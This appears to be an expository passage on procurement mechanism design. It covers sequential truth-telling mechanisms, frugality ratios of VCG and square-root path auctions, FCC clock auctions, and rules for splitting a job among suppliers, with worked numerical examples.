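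Suppose A's cost is either 10 or 14. B knows which it is, but the buyer doesn't, and the buyer wants to pay A exactly its cost. The following mechanism is adapted from a trading example in Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*:

1. A states its cost. If it says 10, it gets the job at 10.
2. If A says 14, B may challenge the claim. If B does not, A gets the job at 14.
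3. If B challenges, A pays a fine of 9 and may take the job at 12. If A accepts, B receives a reward of 9. If A refuses, B pays a fine of 9 and the buyer does the job itself.

If A's cost is 10, it will accept the offer of 12 after a challenge, because it earns 2 on the job. B therefore gains 9 by challenging a false claim. A would lose 7 after the fine, so it does better to tell the truth and earn zero. If A's cost is 14, it will refuse the offer of 12. B would then pay the fine, so it does not challenge, and A gets the job at 14. The only subgame-perfect equilibrium is truthful, and the buyer pays A's cost.

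Moore and Repullo show that mechanisms of this type can implement almost any goal. These mechanisms need at most three stages, and under reasonable conditions they work with only two participants. In theory, the buyer can therefore take all of A's profit, as it can with side payments when private costs are correlated.

### When costs are almost common knowledge

This mechanism relies on B trusting its own information about A's cost. Suppose A knows its cost, which is equally likely to be 10 or 14, and B's information is right 99 percent of the time. If B expects A to be honest, it will believe a claim of 14 even when its own information indicates 10. B then has no reason to challenge, so A could earn 4 by lying when its cost is 10. Complete honesty is therefore no longer an equilibrium.

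Aghion and colleagues prove a general version of this result. When no DSIC mechanism could achieve the same goal as a Moore–Repullo mechanism, small errors in information can eliminate the latter's truthful pure-strategy equilibrium. These are the cases where the buyer most needs a sequential mechanism, because a DSIC one cannot replace it.

The damage may be small, because the result does not rule out mixed equilibria that are nearly truthful. In one equilibrium of the example, A lies roughly 1 percent of the time when its cost is 10. B challenges about 37 percent of the claims that contradict its information, which is just enough to make A indifferent between lying and telling the truth.

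Small errors can also create much worse equilibria. Suppose A is slightly unsure of its own cost. A might always claim 14 and B might never challenge, because B expects that A would take a challenge as a sign that A's cost really is 14, refuse the offer of 12, and leave B to pay the fine. Aghion and colleagues prove that any finite sequential mechanism that implements a non-monotonic goal has an unwanted equilibrium under arbitrarily small errors.

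Chung and Ely (2002), in *Implementation with Near-Complete Information*, had found a similar problem in mechanisms that rely on participants avoiding dominated strategies. In a procurement version of one of their examples, supplier A's cost is 10 or 14, and supplier B's is 13. The buyer plans to give A the job at 15. B decides whether to contest this, and at the same time A says whether it would do the job for 12. If B contests and A said yes, A does the job for 12 and B pays a small fine. If B contests and A said no, B gets the job at 14.

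If A's cost is 14, A should say no and B should contest, so that the cheaper supplier does the work. But A's answer does not matter if B does not contest, so there is another PNE in which A says yes, B does not contest and A does the work. An analyst can dismiss this equilibrium if A is certain that its cost is 14, because saying yes is then dominated. But suppose A thinks there is a tiny chance that its cost is 10. If B would contest only in that case, saying yes is A's best answer. Saying yes is then no longer dominated, so the analyst cannot dismiss the unwanted equilibrium in this way.

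Chung and Ely prove that, under fairly general conditions, only monotonic goals can still be achieved when participants have doubts of this kind. They add that the problem is much less serious if participants are sure of their own preferences, because a dominated strategy then stays dominated however unsure they are about others. *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016), a Bank of England working paper, similarly argues in response to Aghion and colleagues that people typically know their own preferences better than anyone else does. Suppliers, too, usually know their own costs better than anyone else does.

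An unwanted equilibrium can arise even when a supplier knows its cost. In the sequential example with slightly unreliable information, suppose A must take part. A might always say 10, even with a cost of 14, because it expects B to treat any claim of 14 as a lie and would rather lose 4 on the job than pay a fine of 9. Since A never claims 14, B never learns that such a claim could be true. B's interpretation of a claim of 14 is rather implausible, but subgame perfection and its usual extension to uncertain costs do not rule out this equilibrium.

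### Laboratory tests

Sequential mechanisms can fail even when participants have perfect information. *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, 2016) tested a Moore–Repullo mechanism with subjects playing buyers and sellers. A substantial number of buyers lied about the good's value even when both sides knew it. Many of these lies stemmed from pessimistic beliefs.

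*Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2021) identifies retaliation as another reason for failure. Large fines led subjects to punish people who had challenged them, even when the challenges were justified. The online appendix models retaliation in terms of how much of their own money people would give up to reduce another person's payoff by one dollar.

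The same calculation shows that retaliation is cheap in the procurement example. Suppose A has a cost of 10, claims 14 and faces a challenge. If A refuses the offer of 12, it gives up a profit of 2. B pays a fine of 9 instead of receiving a reward of 9, so it is 18 worse off. A will therefore retaliate if it is willing to give up about 11 cents for each dollar B loses. If B expects this, it will not challenge, and A can lie safely. Making the fines and the reward ten times larger would reduce the 11 cents to about 1 cent.

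The buyer could keep most of A's fine and reduce B's reward and penalty to 0.50 each. A would then have to give up 2 to cost B only 1, but B would have little to gain from challenging. B also has less reason to challenge than the sellers in these experiments, who lost money if a buyer's lie succeeded, because in procurement A's lie harms the buyer and not B.

Fehr and colleagues used their findings to design a new mechanism, which achieved high rates of truth-telling. According to the appendix, the mechanism is meant to make sellers feel aggrieved exactly when they should challenge a lie. This might be hard to reproduce when the challenger is a rival whom the lie does not hurt.

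Other mechanisms rely less on participants punishing each other. In one that Holden and colleagues propose, adapted here for procurement, A states its cost and gets the job at that price. B also states A's cost, but B's payoff does not depend on its answer. If the two figures differ, A pays a large fine. B will tell the truth if it has even a slight preference for honesty, and A must then do the same to avoid the fine. But a rival is a risky choice for B's role because it might lie out of spite to make A pay the fine, or accept a small bribe to confirm a false figure.

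Chen, Holden and colleagues (*Getting Dynamic Implementation to Work*, 2023) developed two-stage mechanisms that can implement any goal when information is complete and are robust to small amounts of uncertainty. One of these mechanisms performed well in their experiments, with and without complete information. They also found that it produced more truth-telling and greater efficiency than several earlier mechanisms, and that subjects were willing to use it when they had a choice. The failures of Moore–Repullo mechanisms therefore do not show that every elaborate mechanism will fail.

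### What a buyer could use

A buyer who can run a competitive first-price auction may have little to gain from these mechanisms. With known costs of 10 for A and 12 for B, and no bids below cost, the usual equilibrium price is 12, so paying A exactly its cost would save only 2. If B's cost were 18, the saving would be 8. Cross-reports and challenges are therefore most attractive when one supplier has a large cost advantage. But a supplier that expects to be paid only its cost has no reason to lower that cost.

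Collusion could easily cancel out the saving. In the sequential example, A and B together earn 4 from an unchallenged lie and nothing from the truth. Firms that know each other's costs well may also find it easier to agree not to challenge lies. If bidders can use false identities, one firm could enter under two names and confirm its own lies.

The buyer also needs to know a lot about the possible costs. An offer of 12 can distinguish a cost of 10 from a cost of 14, but not from a cost of 11. With many possible costs, the buyer needs a suitable offer for each claim and fines large enough to deter every lie. It must also be able to collect these fines and carry out its threats. If A refuses the offer of 12 and the buyer's own cost is 20, both would gain by agreeing on a price of 15. *Implementation Theory* notes that some mechanisms stop working if participants can renegotiate bad outcomes.

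The survey also says that the mechanisms in this literature are not meant to be realistic, and that applications call for much simpler ones. A first-price auction already lets suppliers act on what they know about one another, because a rival can undercut a price that is too high and win the job. The buyer does not need to collect fines, judge conflicting reports or know which costs are possible.

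## What each concept implies for the price of hiring a team

For a single job with known costs, the usual first-price equilibrium gives the same price as the second-price auction. The prices can differ greatly when the buyer needs several suppliers at once. Suppose five links form a chain between two points, and a rival link, R, connects the same points. Each link in the chain costs its owner 0, and R costs 1.

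Under the VCG mechanism, the buyer hires the chain. Each of its five suppliers could have bid up to 1 and still won, because the other four bid 0. The buyer therefore pays each supplier 1, or 5 in total. *Frugal Mechanism Design via Spectral Techniques* (Chen, Elkind and colleagues, 2009) uses the same example with n links, for which VCG pays n.

In a first-price auction with known costs, the five winning bids add up to only 1 in equilibrium, assuming that the chain wins ties and R does not bid below its cost. If the bids added up to more, R could profitably undercut them, and if they added up to less, any winner could raise its bid. For example, each of the five could bid 0.20.

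The chain costs 1 less than R. In the first-price auction, its five suppliers have to share this gap, but VCG pays each of them the whole gap because it calculates each supplier's threshold payment with the other four bids held at 0. If one supplier bid 1, the other four thresholds would fall to 0. More generally, if a chain of k links costs C in total and the next-cheapest route costs D and shares no links with it, the buyer pays C + k(D − C) under VCG and D in the first-price equilibrium.

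### A benchmark for overpayment

The cheapest team's true cost is a poor benchmark for overpayment. If one supplier has a cost of 0 and its only rival has a cost of 1, a second-price auction pays 1, which is a reasonable price, but the ratio of the payment to the lowest cost is infinite. Archer and Tardos instead compared the payment for a route with the cost of the cheapest route that shares no links with it.

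Karlin and colleagues show that there may be no route that avoids every link of the cheapest one, even if the buyer could still find a route after losing any single link. Suppose points s and t are connected through two other points, X and Y. Links s–X, X–Y and Y–t cost 0, and links s–Y and X–t cost 1. The cheapest route uses the three free links, and every other route uses at least one of them.

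Karlin and colleagues therefore propose a benchmark, ν(c), that exists whenever no supplier belongs to every feasible team. Let S be the cheapest team. Then ν(c) is the lowest total that the bids of S's members can have under three conditions:

1. No supplier bids below its cost.
2. For every other feasible team T, (sum of bids over members of S outside T) ≤ (sum of costs over members of T outside S).
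3. For every member of S, there is a feasible team T without that member for which condition 2 holds with equality.

Under the second condition, no other team can profitably undercut S. Under the third, no winner can raise its bid without losing the job. ν(c) is 1 in the chain example and also in the network with X and Y, where link X–Y bids 1 and the other two winning links bid 0. VCG pays each of the three winning links 1.

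These conditions only approximate the cheapest first-price equilibrium. Karlin and colleagues note that an exact equilibrium may not exist, depending on how the buyer breaks ties, and that a team other than S may win in the cheapest one. The benchmark also assumes that losers bid at least their costs. With a single job and costs of 10, 12 and 15, ν(c) is 12, but without that assumption a first-price auction can also have pure equilibria with prices as low as 10.

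The frugality ratio of a truthful mechanism M is its payment relative to this benchmark in the worst case:

φ(M) = max over all costs c of [ M's total payment / ν(c) ]

Strictly, this ratio is a supremum, since there may be no single worst case. Karlin and colleagues treat it as the cost of requiring truthfulness. For the five-link chain and R, VCG's ratio is 5.

More competition can raise the benchmark ν(c). Suppose a second free link opens between X and Y. The original X–Y link can no longer charge anything, which allows s–X and Y–t to charge 1 each. ν(c) rises from 1 to 2, while VCG's payment falls from 3 to 2. Kempe, Salek and Moore (2009), in *Frugal and Truthful Auctions for Vertex Covers, Flows, and Cuts*, list this among several defects of ν(c), which is also hard to compute. They use the highest total that meets the conditions instead of the lowest. In this network, the highest total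 is 2 with or without the new link. For routes, the two benchmarks differ by at most a factor of 2, according to Elkind, Goldberg and Goldberg in *Frugality Ratios And Improved Truthful Mechanisms for Vertex Cover*.

### When VCG does not overpay

Karlin and colleagues prove that VCG has a frugality ratio of 1 exactly when the feasible teams are the bases of a monopoly-free matroid. "Monopoly-free" means that no supplier belongs to every team. The teams are the bases of a matroid if, for any two teams S and T, the members of S outside T can be paired with the members of T outside S so that replacing any one of these members of S with its partner gives a feasible team.

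The spanning trees of a network, which are the smallest sets of links that connect all its points, meet this condition. Suppose a buyer wants to connect six towns on a ring, with one possible link between each pair of neighbours. Any five links are enough. If five links cost 0 and the sixth costs 1, then under VCG the buyer hires the five zero-cost links and pays each 1, for a total of 5.

The payment is the same as for the five-link chain, but now ν(c) is also 5. The sixth link can replace any one winner but not two at once, so each winner can bid 1 whatever the other winners bid. In the chain example, R replaces all five links together, so R's cost limits the total of their bids.

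If the teams do not form a matroid, VCG pays more than the benchmark for some values of the costs. The simplest case is a team S that competes with a smaller team T. Suppose each member of S costs 0, each member of T outside S costs 1, and everyone else is prohibitively expensive. Under the benchmark, the members of S outside T can together charge at most the total cost of the members of T outside S. VCG pays each member of S outside T at least 1, so together they receive more than that total, because S has more members outside T than T has outside S.

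### Why every truthful mechanism can overpay for a route

Other truthful mechanisms can also overpay. Elkind, Sahai and Steiglitz prove in *Frugality in Path Auctions* that on two separate chains of n links each, any truthful mechanism can end up paying at least about n/2 times the cost of the losing chain.

To see why, suppose chains P and Q have five links each. In each chain, one link costs 1 and the other four cost 0, which gives 25 possible cases. The mechanism must choose a chain in each case, and the expensive link in the chain it does not choose takes a loss. The 25 losses are divided among 10 links, so at least one link has three or more.

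Suppose this link is in Q. When it is Q's expensive link, P wins for at least three of the five possible positions of P's expensive link. Now suppose Q's expensive link still costs 1, but every link in P costs 0. P must still win, because its bids have only fallen. Each link in those three positions could have bid 1 and won, so the buyer must pay each of them at least 1. The buyer therefore pays at least 3 in total, although Q costs only 1.

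Chen and colleagues raise the lower bound on the frugality ratio to √(s₁s₂) for chains of s₁ and s₂ links, under a mild technical condition on the payments. For two chains of five links, the bound is 5, which is also VCG's ratio, so no truthful mechanism that meets the condition has a better ratio than VCG.

### The square-root mechanism

When the two chains differ in length, VCG is no longer the best truthful mechanism by this measure. Karlin and colleagues propose multiplying each chain's total bid by the square root of its number of links, hiring the chain with the lower result, and paying each winner its threshold payment.

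With the five-link chain and R, the buyer multiplies the chain's total bid by √5, or about 2.24. If only R has a cost, each link in the chain could bid up to 1/√5 and still win, so the buyer pays √5 in total. If only one link in the chain has a cost, R wins and could have bid up to √5.

| Costs | VCG pays | Square-root mechanism pays | Benchmark ν(c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R costs 1, all five links cost 0 | 5 | 2.24 | 1 |
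| One link costs 1, R and the other four cost 0 | 1 | 2.24 | 1 |

The mechanism improves on VCG's worst case but in exchange pays more in another case. A larger multiplier for the chain would lower the payment in the first row and raise the payment in the second.

The buyer also gives up efficiency. If each link in the chain costs 0.10, the chain costs 0.50, which the square-root mechanism counts as 1.12. The buyer therefore hires R, whose cost is 1, and pays it 1.12. Under VCG, the buyer would hire the chain and pay 3. The square-root mechanism saves the buyer money but doubles the social cost from 0.50 to 1.

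In a larger network, the mechanism first finds the two routes that share no links and have the lowest combined bid, and ignores all other links. These routes may meet at some points. Between each meeting point and the next, the buyer uses the square-root rule to choose one of the two stretches. Karlin and colleagues prove that the frugality ratio is at most 2√2 times the lowest possible for that network. Chen and colleagues reduce this factor to 2 with their lower bound, and also show that the mechanism is optimal if the benchmark is the highest total instead of the lowest.

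### Later mechanisms

Chen et al. and Kempe et al. independently extended this approach to other kinds of team. Their mechanisms first remove suppliers until competition is minimal. Chen et al. then treat two suppliers as neighbours if every remaining feasible team needs at least one of them. In the chain example, R is a neighbour of all five links, but no two links are neighbours.

The buyer divides each supplier's bid by a weight w and hires the team with the lowest total. The weights satisfy the same equation for every supplier u:

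(sum of the weights of u's neighbours) = α × (u's weight)

The weights form an eigenvector of the matrix that records which suppliers are neighbours, and α is the matrix's largest eigenvalue. Suppose only supplier u has a positive cost, x. Its neighbours all win, and each neighbour v could have bid up to x × (v's weight)/(u's weight) and still won. These threshold payments add up to αx, so the buyer overpays by the same factor whichever supplier has the cost. For the chain and R, α is √5 and R's weight is √5 times that of each link, which gives the square-root mechanism.

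The method also works for a buyer who needs several separate routes or who must hire the owners of enough points in a network to monitor every link. For the monitoring problem, Kempe and colleagues use a different matrix that keeps the ratio within a constant factor of the lowest possible on every network, but the weights may be hard to compute. Chen and colleagues' weights are easy to compute but lack that guarantee on some networks.

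Karlin and colleagues suggested studying buyers who have partial information about costs or a fixed budget, and later papers consider versions of both. *Mechanism Design with Predictions* (2022) gives the buyer a prediction of each link's cost. The frugality ratio of its truthful mechanism, measured against the second-cheapest route, depends on the largest factor by which any prediction is wrong.

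*From Welfare to Utility* (2026) considers a buyer who has a fixed budget and a known value for each supplier's work, and who does not need a complete team. The buyer ranks suppliers by value per dollar of cost and hires down the list as long as the next supplier's cost per unit of value is at most the budget divided by the total value hired, including that supplier's. If one supplier alone offers a large enough surplus, the buyer hires only that supplier. Truthful bidding is a dominant strategy, and payments never exceed the budget.

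Another option is to use an incentive condition weaker than DSIC. *Willy Wonka Mechanisms* (2024) describes a procurement auction of this kind that never pays more than twice the cost of the second-best team, as long as every supplier has some possible team in which it is not the only winner. This does not contradict the lower bounds, which apply to DSIC mechanisms. A stronger condition can increase overpayment. Kempe and colleagues cite work by Iwasaki and colleagues on truthful mechanisms that also give suppliers no reason to use false identities. The frugality ratios of these mechanisms can grow exponentially.

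### What first-price auctions pay for routes

Immorlica and colleagues bound the payment in a first-price auction directly. Suppose a buyer needs k routes that have no links in common, and let c(k) be the lowest total cost of k such routes. In a strong ε-equilibrium, which must also withstand joint changes of bids by groups, the buyer pays at most

k × [c(k + 1) − c(k)] + knε

where n is the number of links in the network. They also prove that VCG pays at least k × [c(k + 1) − c(k)]. The first-price auction therefore costs at most knε more than VCG, and may cost much less. Suppose the buyer needs two routes and can choose from two five-link chains that cost 0 and a single link that costs 1. The first-price auction costs at most about 2, while VCG pays each of the ten winning links 1.

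The proof compares the winning routes with the cheapest set of k + 1 routes. Sending k/(k + 1) of a unit of traffic along each route in the larger set would give the buyer all the capacity it needs, so the winning routes' price cannot exceed k/(k + 1) of the larger set's price. In the example, if the two chains charge B in total, the three routes cost B + 1, since the losing link bids about its cost. Then B ≤ (2/3)(B + 1), so B is at most 2.

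This bound relies on the assumptions that losing suppliers can coordinate, as in the earlier team example, and that every supplier knows how many routes the buyer needs. In an example from Immorlica and colleagues, four parallel links have different costs and the buyer is equally likely to need one, two or three of them. A lower bid wins more often but earns less per win, so bids cycle as in the search-advertising example and no pure equilibrium exists, not even an approximate one.

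Approximate equilibria exist if each supplier instead states a cost and, separately, the average profit it wants. If the buyer expects to use a supplier half the time, it pays that supplier's stated cost plus twice its stated profit each time it uses the supplier. The supplier's average profit then does not depend on how often it works, which removes the trade-off. Immorlica and colleagues also bound the payments in a randomized version of this auction, but less tightly than when demand is known.

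### How much of the extra payment comes from private information

The frugality ratio compares a truthful mechanism for private costs with a benchmark based on known costs. A high ratio could therefore result from the requirement of dominant strategies, the suppliers' private information, or both. Another example from Immorlica and colleagues helps to separate these two causes.

Suppose suppliers A and B can do a job together, C can do it alone at a cost of 1, and D can do it alone at a cost just above 1. A's and B's costs are private, independent and uniform on [0, 1]. The buyer wants to always hire the cheapest team and never pay more than the best alternative team would cost. No mechanism can do both without making some suppliers expect a loss, even if truthful bidding only has to be a Bayes–Nash equilibrium.

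The proof treats A and B as a seller and a buyer. The seller's cost is a, and the buyer values the item at 1 − b. They should trade if a is at most 1 − b, which is also when A and B can do the job together for no more than C. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no mechanism can bring about exactly the worthwhile trades of this kind without an outside subsidy. In the procurement auction, the subsidy is the amount above 1 that the auction's buyer pays A and B.

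When A and B win, VCG pays A 1 − b and B 1 − a, for a total of 2 − a − b, which averages about 1.33. Under Bayesian incentive compatibility, the allocation rule also determines average payments up to a constant, so any mechanism that always hires the cheapest team must pay A and B at least as much on average. With known costs, the first-price equilibrium would pay them 1. The entire difference of 0.33 therefore comes from private information, and requiring only Bayesian incentive compatibility instead of dominant strategies would not save the buyer anything.

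The buyer could cap its payment at 1 by giving up efficiency. Suppose it hires A and B only if their costs, a and b, add up to 0.50 or less, and otherwise hires C for 1. A's threshold payment is then 0.50 − b and B's is 0.50 − a, so the buyer pays them 1 − a − b in total, which is never more than 1. Truthful bidding is still dominant.

Elkind and colleagues find the path auction with the lowest average payment among all mechanisms with a Bayes–Nash equilibrium, when link costs are independent and meet the regularity condition described earlier. The auction hires the route with the lowest total virtual cost and pays each winner its threshold payment. Truthful bidding is therefore a dominant strategy, even though the comparison requires only a Bayes–Nash equilibrium.

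The optimal mechanism can also be much cheaper than VCG. For two chains of n links with exponentially distributed costs, VCG overpays each winning link by an amount that grows like √n, while the optimal mechanism's overpayment grows no faster than log n. The worst-case lower bound applies to both mechanisms, but a buyer who knows the cost distribution can make very large overpayments rare. Real networks may also be less extreme than the examples. Immorlica and colleagues cite an estimate by Feigenbaum and colleagues that VCG would overpay relatively little on average for routes between the networks that make up the Internet.

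### Clock auctions that pay equilibrium prices

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) faced a large problem of this kind when it bought broadcast rights from television stations for about $10.1 billion, in an auction that ended in 2017. It had to fit the remaining stations into fewer channels without interference. Milgrom and Segal (2019), in *Clock Auctions and Radio Spectrum Reallocation*, analyse the type of auction they helped to design for the FCC. The auctioneer gradually lowers the price it offers each station, and a station can leave the auction and stay on air whenever its price falls. If the auctioneer can no longer find room for a station, it stops lowering that station's price. Stations that never leave sell at their last price.

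In a simplified version with three stations and one remaining channel, stations 1 and 3 can share the channel, but station 2 interferes with both. The buyer must therefore buy out either station 2 or both of the others. Suppose stations 1, 2 and 3 value their rights at 1, 10 and 2. Under VCG, the buyer pays 8 to station 1 and 9 to station 3, or 17 in total, although station 2 would have sold for 10.

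Now suppose the auctioneer runs a clock auction and always offers station 2 twice as much as each of the others. Station 2 leaves when its price reaches 10. The other two prices stop at 5 each, so the buyer pays 10 in total.

Milgrom and Segal prove that the winners' prices in a clock auction are also equilibrium bids in a paid-as-bid auction with the same allocation rule, if all the stations know one another's values and the losers bid their own values. In the example, stations 1 and 3 would both bid 5. Truthful bidding is obviously dominant in the clock auction, so here dominant strategies and pure Nash equilibrium lead to the same payments.

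VCG lacks this property because one winner's bid affects another's payment. If station 1 bid 5 instead of 1, VCG's payment to station 3 would fall from 9 to 5, while the clock auction would pay station 3 5 either way. When the teams are the bases of a matroid, a clock auction that offers all replaceable suppliers the same price matches VCG, as one might expect from Karlin and colleagues' theorem.

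The equivalence holds for a given allocation rule, and a clock auction's rule can be expensive. If station 3 valued its rights at 11 instead of 2, it would leave first, when station 2's price was 22. The buyer would then pay station 2 22, compared with 12 under VCG. In the paid-as-bid auction, 22 is an equilibrium bid for station 2 only because that auction, like the clock auction, counts station 2's bid at half its value.

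The lower bounds on frugality ratios also apply to clock auctions. If a clock auction offers R five times as much as each link in the five-link chain, the buyer pays 1 when R costs 1 and the links cost nothing. But if R costs 0 and one link costs 1, the buyer pays 5 to R. If R's offer is instead √5 times each link's, the buyer pays 2.24 in both cases, as with the square-root mechanism.

Milgrom and Segal compared the FCC's clock auction with VCG in five simulations, using 202 stations in and around New York City. The clock auction cost the buyer 14 to 30 percent less than VCG, and 24 percent less on average. The stations it bought were worth an average of 5 percent more to their owners than those in the efficient allocation. Each simulation took more than 90 days of processor time for VCG and about an hour and a half for the clock auction. In the simulations, each station had a separate owner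 who bid truthfully. Before the real auction, however, some investors bought several stations in the same area, and they could profit by keeping one station out of the auction to raise the price of another.

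## One allocation rule under both concepts: splitting a job among suppliers

A buyer that needs a team has to hire several suppliers. Other buyers choose to split a job that one supplier could do alone. In 2004, the United States ran short of influenza vaccine because one of its two suppliers failed to produce its half of the doses. Alcalde and Dahm (2011), in *Competition for Procurement Shares*, use this example to explain why buyers want a second source. Bahrani, Neuder and Weinberg (2026), in *Adversarial Procurement in Blockchains*, describe a similar risk for blockchain protocols. A supplier that did all the computing work could halt the protocol by switching off its machines.

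Garimidi and colleagues study three ways to divide such a job. Two of their mechanisms use the same allocation rule and differ only in what the buyer pays. One payment rule makes truthful bidding a dominant strategy, and the other relies on a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium (PNE). The third is a contest for a fixed budget.

### Shares that fall as bids rise

The shared rule gives supplier i a share of

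xᵢ = bᵢ^(−α) / [b₁^(−α) + … + bₙ^(−α)]

where the buyer chooses α, a positive number. A supplier that bids twice as much as another gets 1/2^α as much work, or a sixteenth if α is 4. When α is close to zero, the shares are almost equal. When it is very large, the lowest bidder does nearly everything.

Garimidi and colleagues show that if suppliers bid their costs, these shares minimize

c₁x₁^(1+1/α) + … + cₙxₙ^(1+1/α)

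among all shares that add up to 1. Without the extra 1/α in the exponent, this would be the social cost, and the cheapest supplier would do everything. With it, each additional piece of work counts for more if the supplier already has a large share. At the minimum, moving a little work from one supplier to another must not help, so cᵢxᵢ^(1/α) must be the same for every supplier. The formula for the shares follows from this. Garimidi and colleagues do not argue that this is the right measure of a fair division. They say that the question is unsettled, and that blockchain designers often take the value of having many suppliers for granted.

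A buyer could also treat the shares as each supplier's chance of doing the whole job. Each job then still depends on one supplier, which may fail to deliver. Bahrani and colleagues propose a different remedy, in which the buyer asks one randomly chosen supplier to do the job and also asks each of several backups with some probability.

### Truthful bidding with the shared rule

Suppose supplier 1 has a cost of 1, supplier 2 has a cost of 2, and α is 4. If both bid truthfully, supplier 1 gets 16/17 of the job, or 94 percent, and supplier 2 gets 6 percent. The social cost is 1.06.

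Each supplier's share falls as its bid rises, so Myerson's lemma gives the payments that make truthful bidding dominant. Supplier 1 would get a share of 16/(16 + t⁴) if it bid t, and supplier 2 would get 1/(1 + t⁴). The buyer therefore pays

p₁ = 1 × 16/17 + ∫ 16/(16 + t⁴) dt ≈ 0.94 + 1.23 = 2.17, with the integral running from 1 upward

p₂ = 2 × 1/17 + ∫ 1/(1 + t⁴) dt ≈ 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.16, with the integral running from 2 upward

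The buyer pays a total of 2.33, compared with 2 in a second-price auction. Most of the increase goes to supplier 1, because it would keep part of the job even if it bid more than 2.

The area under the curve is finite only if α is greater than 1. Even then, payments can be very high. If supplier 2's cost were 100, the buyer would pay supplier 1 about 111 for work that costs it 1. A ceiling on bids solves this problem because the integrals then stop at the ceiling. With costs of 1 and 2 and a ceiling of 2.50, the total payment falls from 2.33 to about 2.02, and the shares stay the same.

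The rule loses little efficiency when costs differ greatly, because an expensive supplier's share falls faster than its cost rises. With n suppliers, the worst case has one supplier with a cost of 1 and all the others with the same higher cost, r. The social cost is then

[1 + (n − 1)r^(1−α)] / [1 + (n − 1)r^(−α)]

Garimidi and colleagues prove that this is at most 1 + (n/α)^(1/α) if α is at least 1. For 16 suppliers and an α of 4, the bound is 2.41, but the exact expression is at most about 1.48, when r is about 1.98. The bound is loose because the worst r has no simple formula, so the proof uses a lower estimate, here 1.52, and then replaces the result with a simpler, larger expression. A buyer choosing α would do better to use the exact expression.

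### Paying suppliers their bids

Now suppose the buyer keeps the allocation rule but pays each supplier its own bid per unit of work. Supplier i earns (bᵢ − cᵢ)xᵢ, so it has to weigh a higher price against a smaller share. If it raises its bid by 1 percent, its share falls by about α(1 − xᵢ) percent. The best bid balances the two effects:

bᵢ = cᵢ × α(1 − xᵢ) / [α(1 − xᵢ) − 1]

Garimidi and colleagues prove that there is exactly one PNE if α is greater than n/(n − 1), which is 2 for two suppliers. The earlier example in which shares were inversely proportional to bids had no equilibrium because its α is 1.

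With costs of 1 and 2 and α = 4, the equilibrium bids are about 2.95 and 3.34. Supplier 1 gets 62 percent of the job and supplier 2 gets 38 percent. The social cost rises to 1.38 and the buyer pays 3.10. Supplier 1 earns about the same as under truthful bidding, but supplier 2's profit rises from 0.04 to 0.51.

The shares are closer together because supplier 1 adds a much larger mark-up. In equilibrium, no supplier's share can reach 1 − 1/α, which is 75 percent here. At that share, a supplier that raised its bid by 1 percent would lose at most about 1 percent of its work. Its costs would fall but its revenue would not, so it would keep raising its bid.

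This limit ensures the buyer has more than one active supplier, but it can be expensive. Supplier 2 always gets more than a quarter of the job, whatever its cost. If its cost were 100, the social cost would be about 26, compared with just over 1 under truthful bidding. In general, if the highest cost is C times the lowest, the worst-case price of anarchy is between C/α and C.

For values of α up to 5, Garimidi and colleagues prove that the worst case has one supplier with a cost of 1 and all the others with a cost of C. The introduction to their paper gives a price of anarchy of 1.4 for 16 suppliers, but their own equilibrium equation gives about 1.66 with one cost of 1, fifteen costs of 2 and an α of 4. Competition from the extra suppliers lowers the mark-ups, which reduces the buyer's payment from 3.10 to about 2.33. The extra suppliers also raise the social cost by taking work away from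 the cheapest supplier.

A bid ceiling changes the equilibrium, and Garimidi and colleagues leave the general case open. In the two-supplier example with a ceiling of 2.50, supplier 2 always does best to bid the ceiling, and supplier 1 then bids about 2.34. The buyer pays about 2.41 instead of 3.10, but supplier 2's share rises to 44 percent.

### An older share auction with a price ceiling

Alcalde and Dahm's 2011 paper also divides a job between two suppliers and pays them their bids, but its allocation rule depends on a price ceiling, H. In the simplest version, the supplier that asks for the higher price gets a share of

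(H − higher price) / [2 × (H − lower price)]

The other supplier gets the rest of the job. When costs are commonly known, there is a unique pure Nash equilibrium, in which the higher-cost supplier asks for a price halfway between its cost and the ceiling.

This auction can cost the buyer less than a second-price auction. With costs of 1 and 2 and a ceiling of 2.05, supplier 2 asks for 2.025 and gets 11 percent of the job. Supplier 1 asks for only about 1.94 because a lower price wins it a larger share. The buyer pays about 1.95 in total, compared with 2 in a second-price auction. But the buyer needs to know a lot about the costs to choose a ceiling this good. With a ceiling of 3, it would pay 2.37. Alcalde and Dahm also study a version with an adjustable exponent, and prove that there is always an exponent that brings the total below the second-lowest cost, though choosing it requires similar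 knowledge.

*Dual Sourcing with Price Discovery* (Alcalde and Dahm, 2016) extends the auction to three or more suppliers with private costs. The price falls until every supplier has left, the third-lowest exit price becomes the ceiling, and the last two to leave share the job. The paper concludes that suppliers have weakly dominant strategies, which lead to the same prices and shares as when costs are known. If so, the buyer could get the same outcome under both solution concepts.

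That conclusion does not hold for dominance as defined here, because the price at which one supplier leaves can affect when its rival leaves. Suppose a third supplier's cost of 3 sets the ceiling. Supplier 2 should then leave at 2.50, after which supplier 1 leaves at 2.29 and supplier 2 earns about 0.177. If supplier 2 left at 2.67 instead, as a supplier with a cost of 2.33 would, supplier 1 would leave at 2.42 and supplier 2 would earn about 0.192. Leaving at 2.50 is best against any fixed lower price, but not when supplier 1 responds to supplier 2's exit.

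### A contest for a fixed budget

Garimidi and colleagues' third mechanism is based on Tullock contests, in which people spend money to compete for a prize and each person's chance of winning is proportional to their spending. In the procurement version, the buyer offers a budget, B, and each supplier's bid is an amount it gives up to compete for the work. Supplier i gets a share and a net payment of

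xᵢ = bᵢ / (b₁ + … + bₙ)

pᵢ = Bxᵢ − bᵢ

A higher bid therefore brings more work, unlike in an ordinary procurement auction. The supplier's profit is (B − cᵢ)xᵢ − bᵢ.

If all the bids add up to S, a small increase in a supplier's bid raises its share by (1 − xᵢ)/S for each unit of money. In equilibrium, the extra profit from this must equal the extra bid, so a supplier that takes part has a share of

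xᵢ = 1 − S/(B − cᵢ)

The shares must add up to 1, which determines S. With costs of 1 and 2 and a budget of 3, S is 2/3. Supplier 1 bids 0.44 and gets 67 percent of the job, and supplier 2 bids 0.22 and gets 33 percent. The social cost is 1.33. The buyer pays 3 and receives 0.67 in bids, for a net payment of 2.33.

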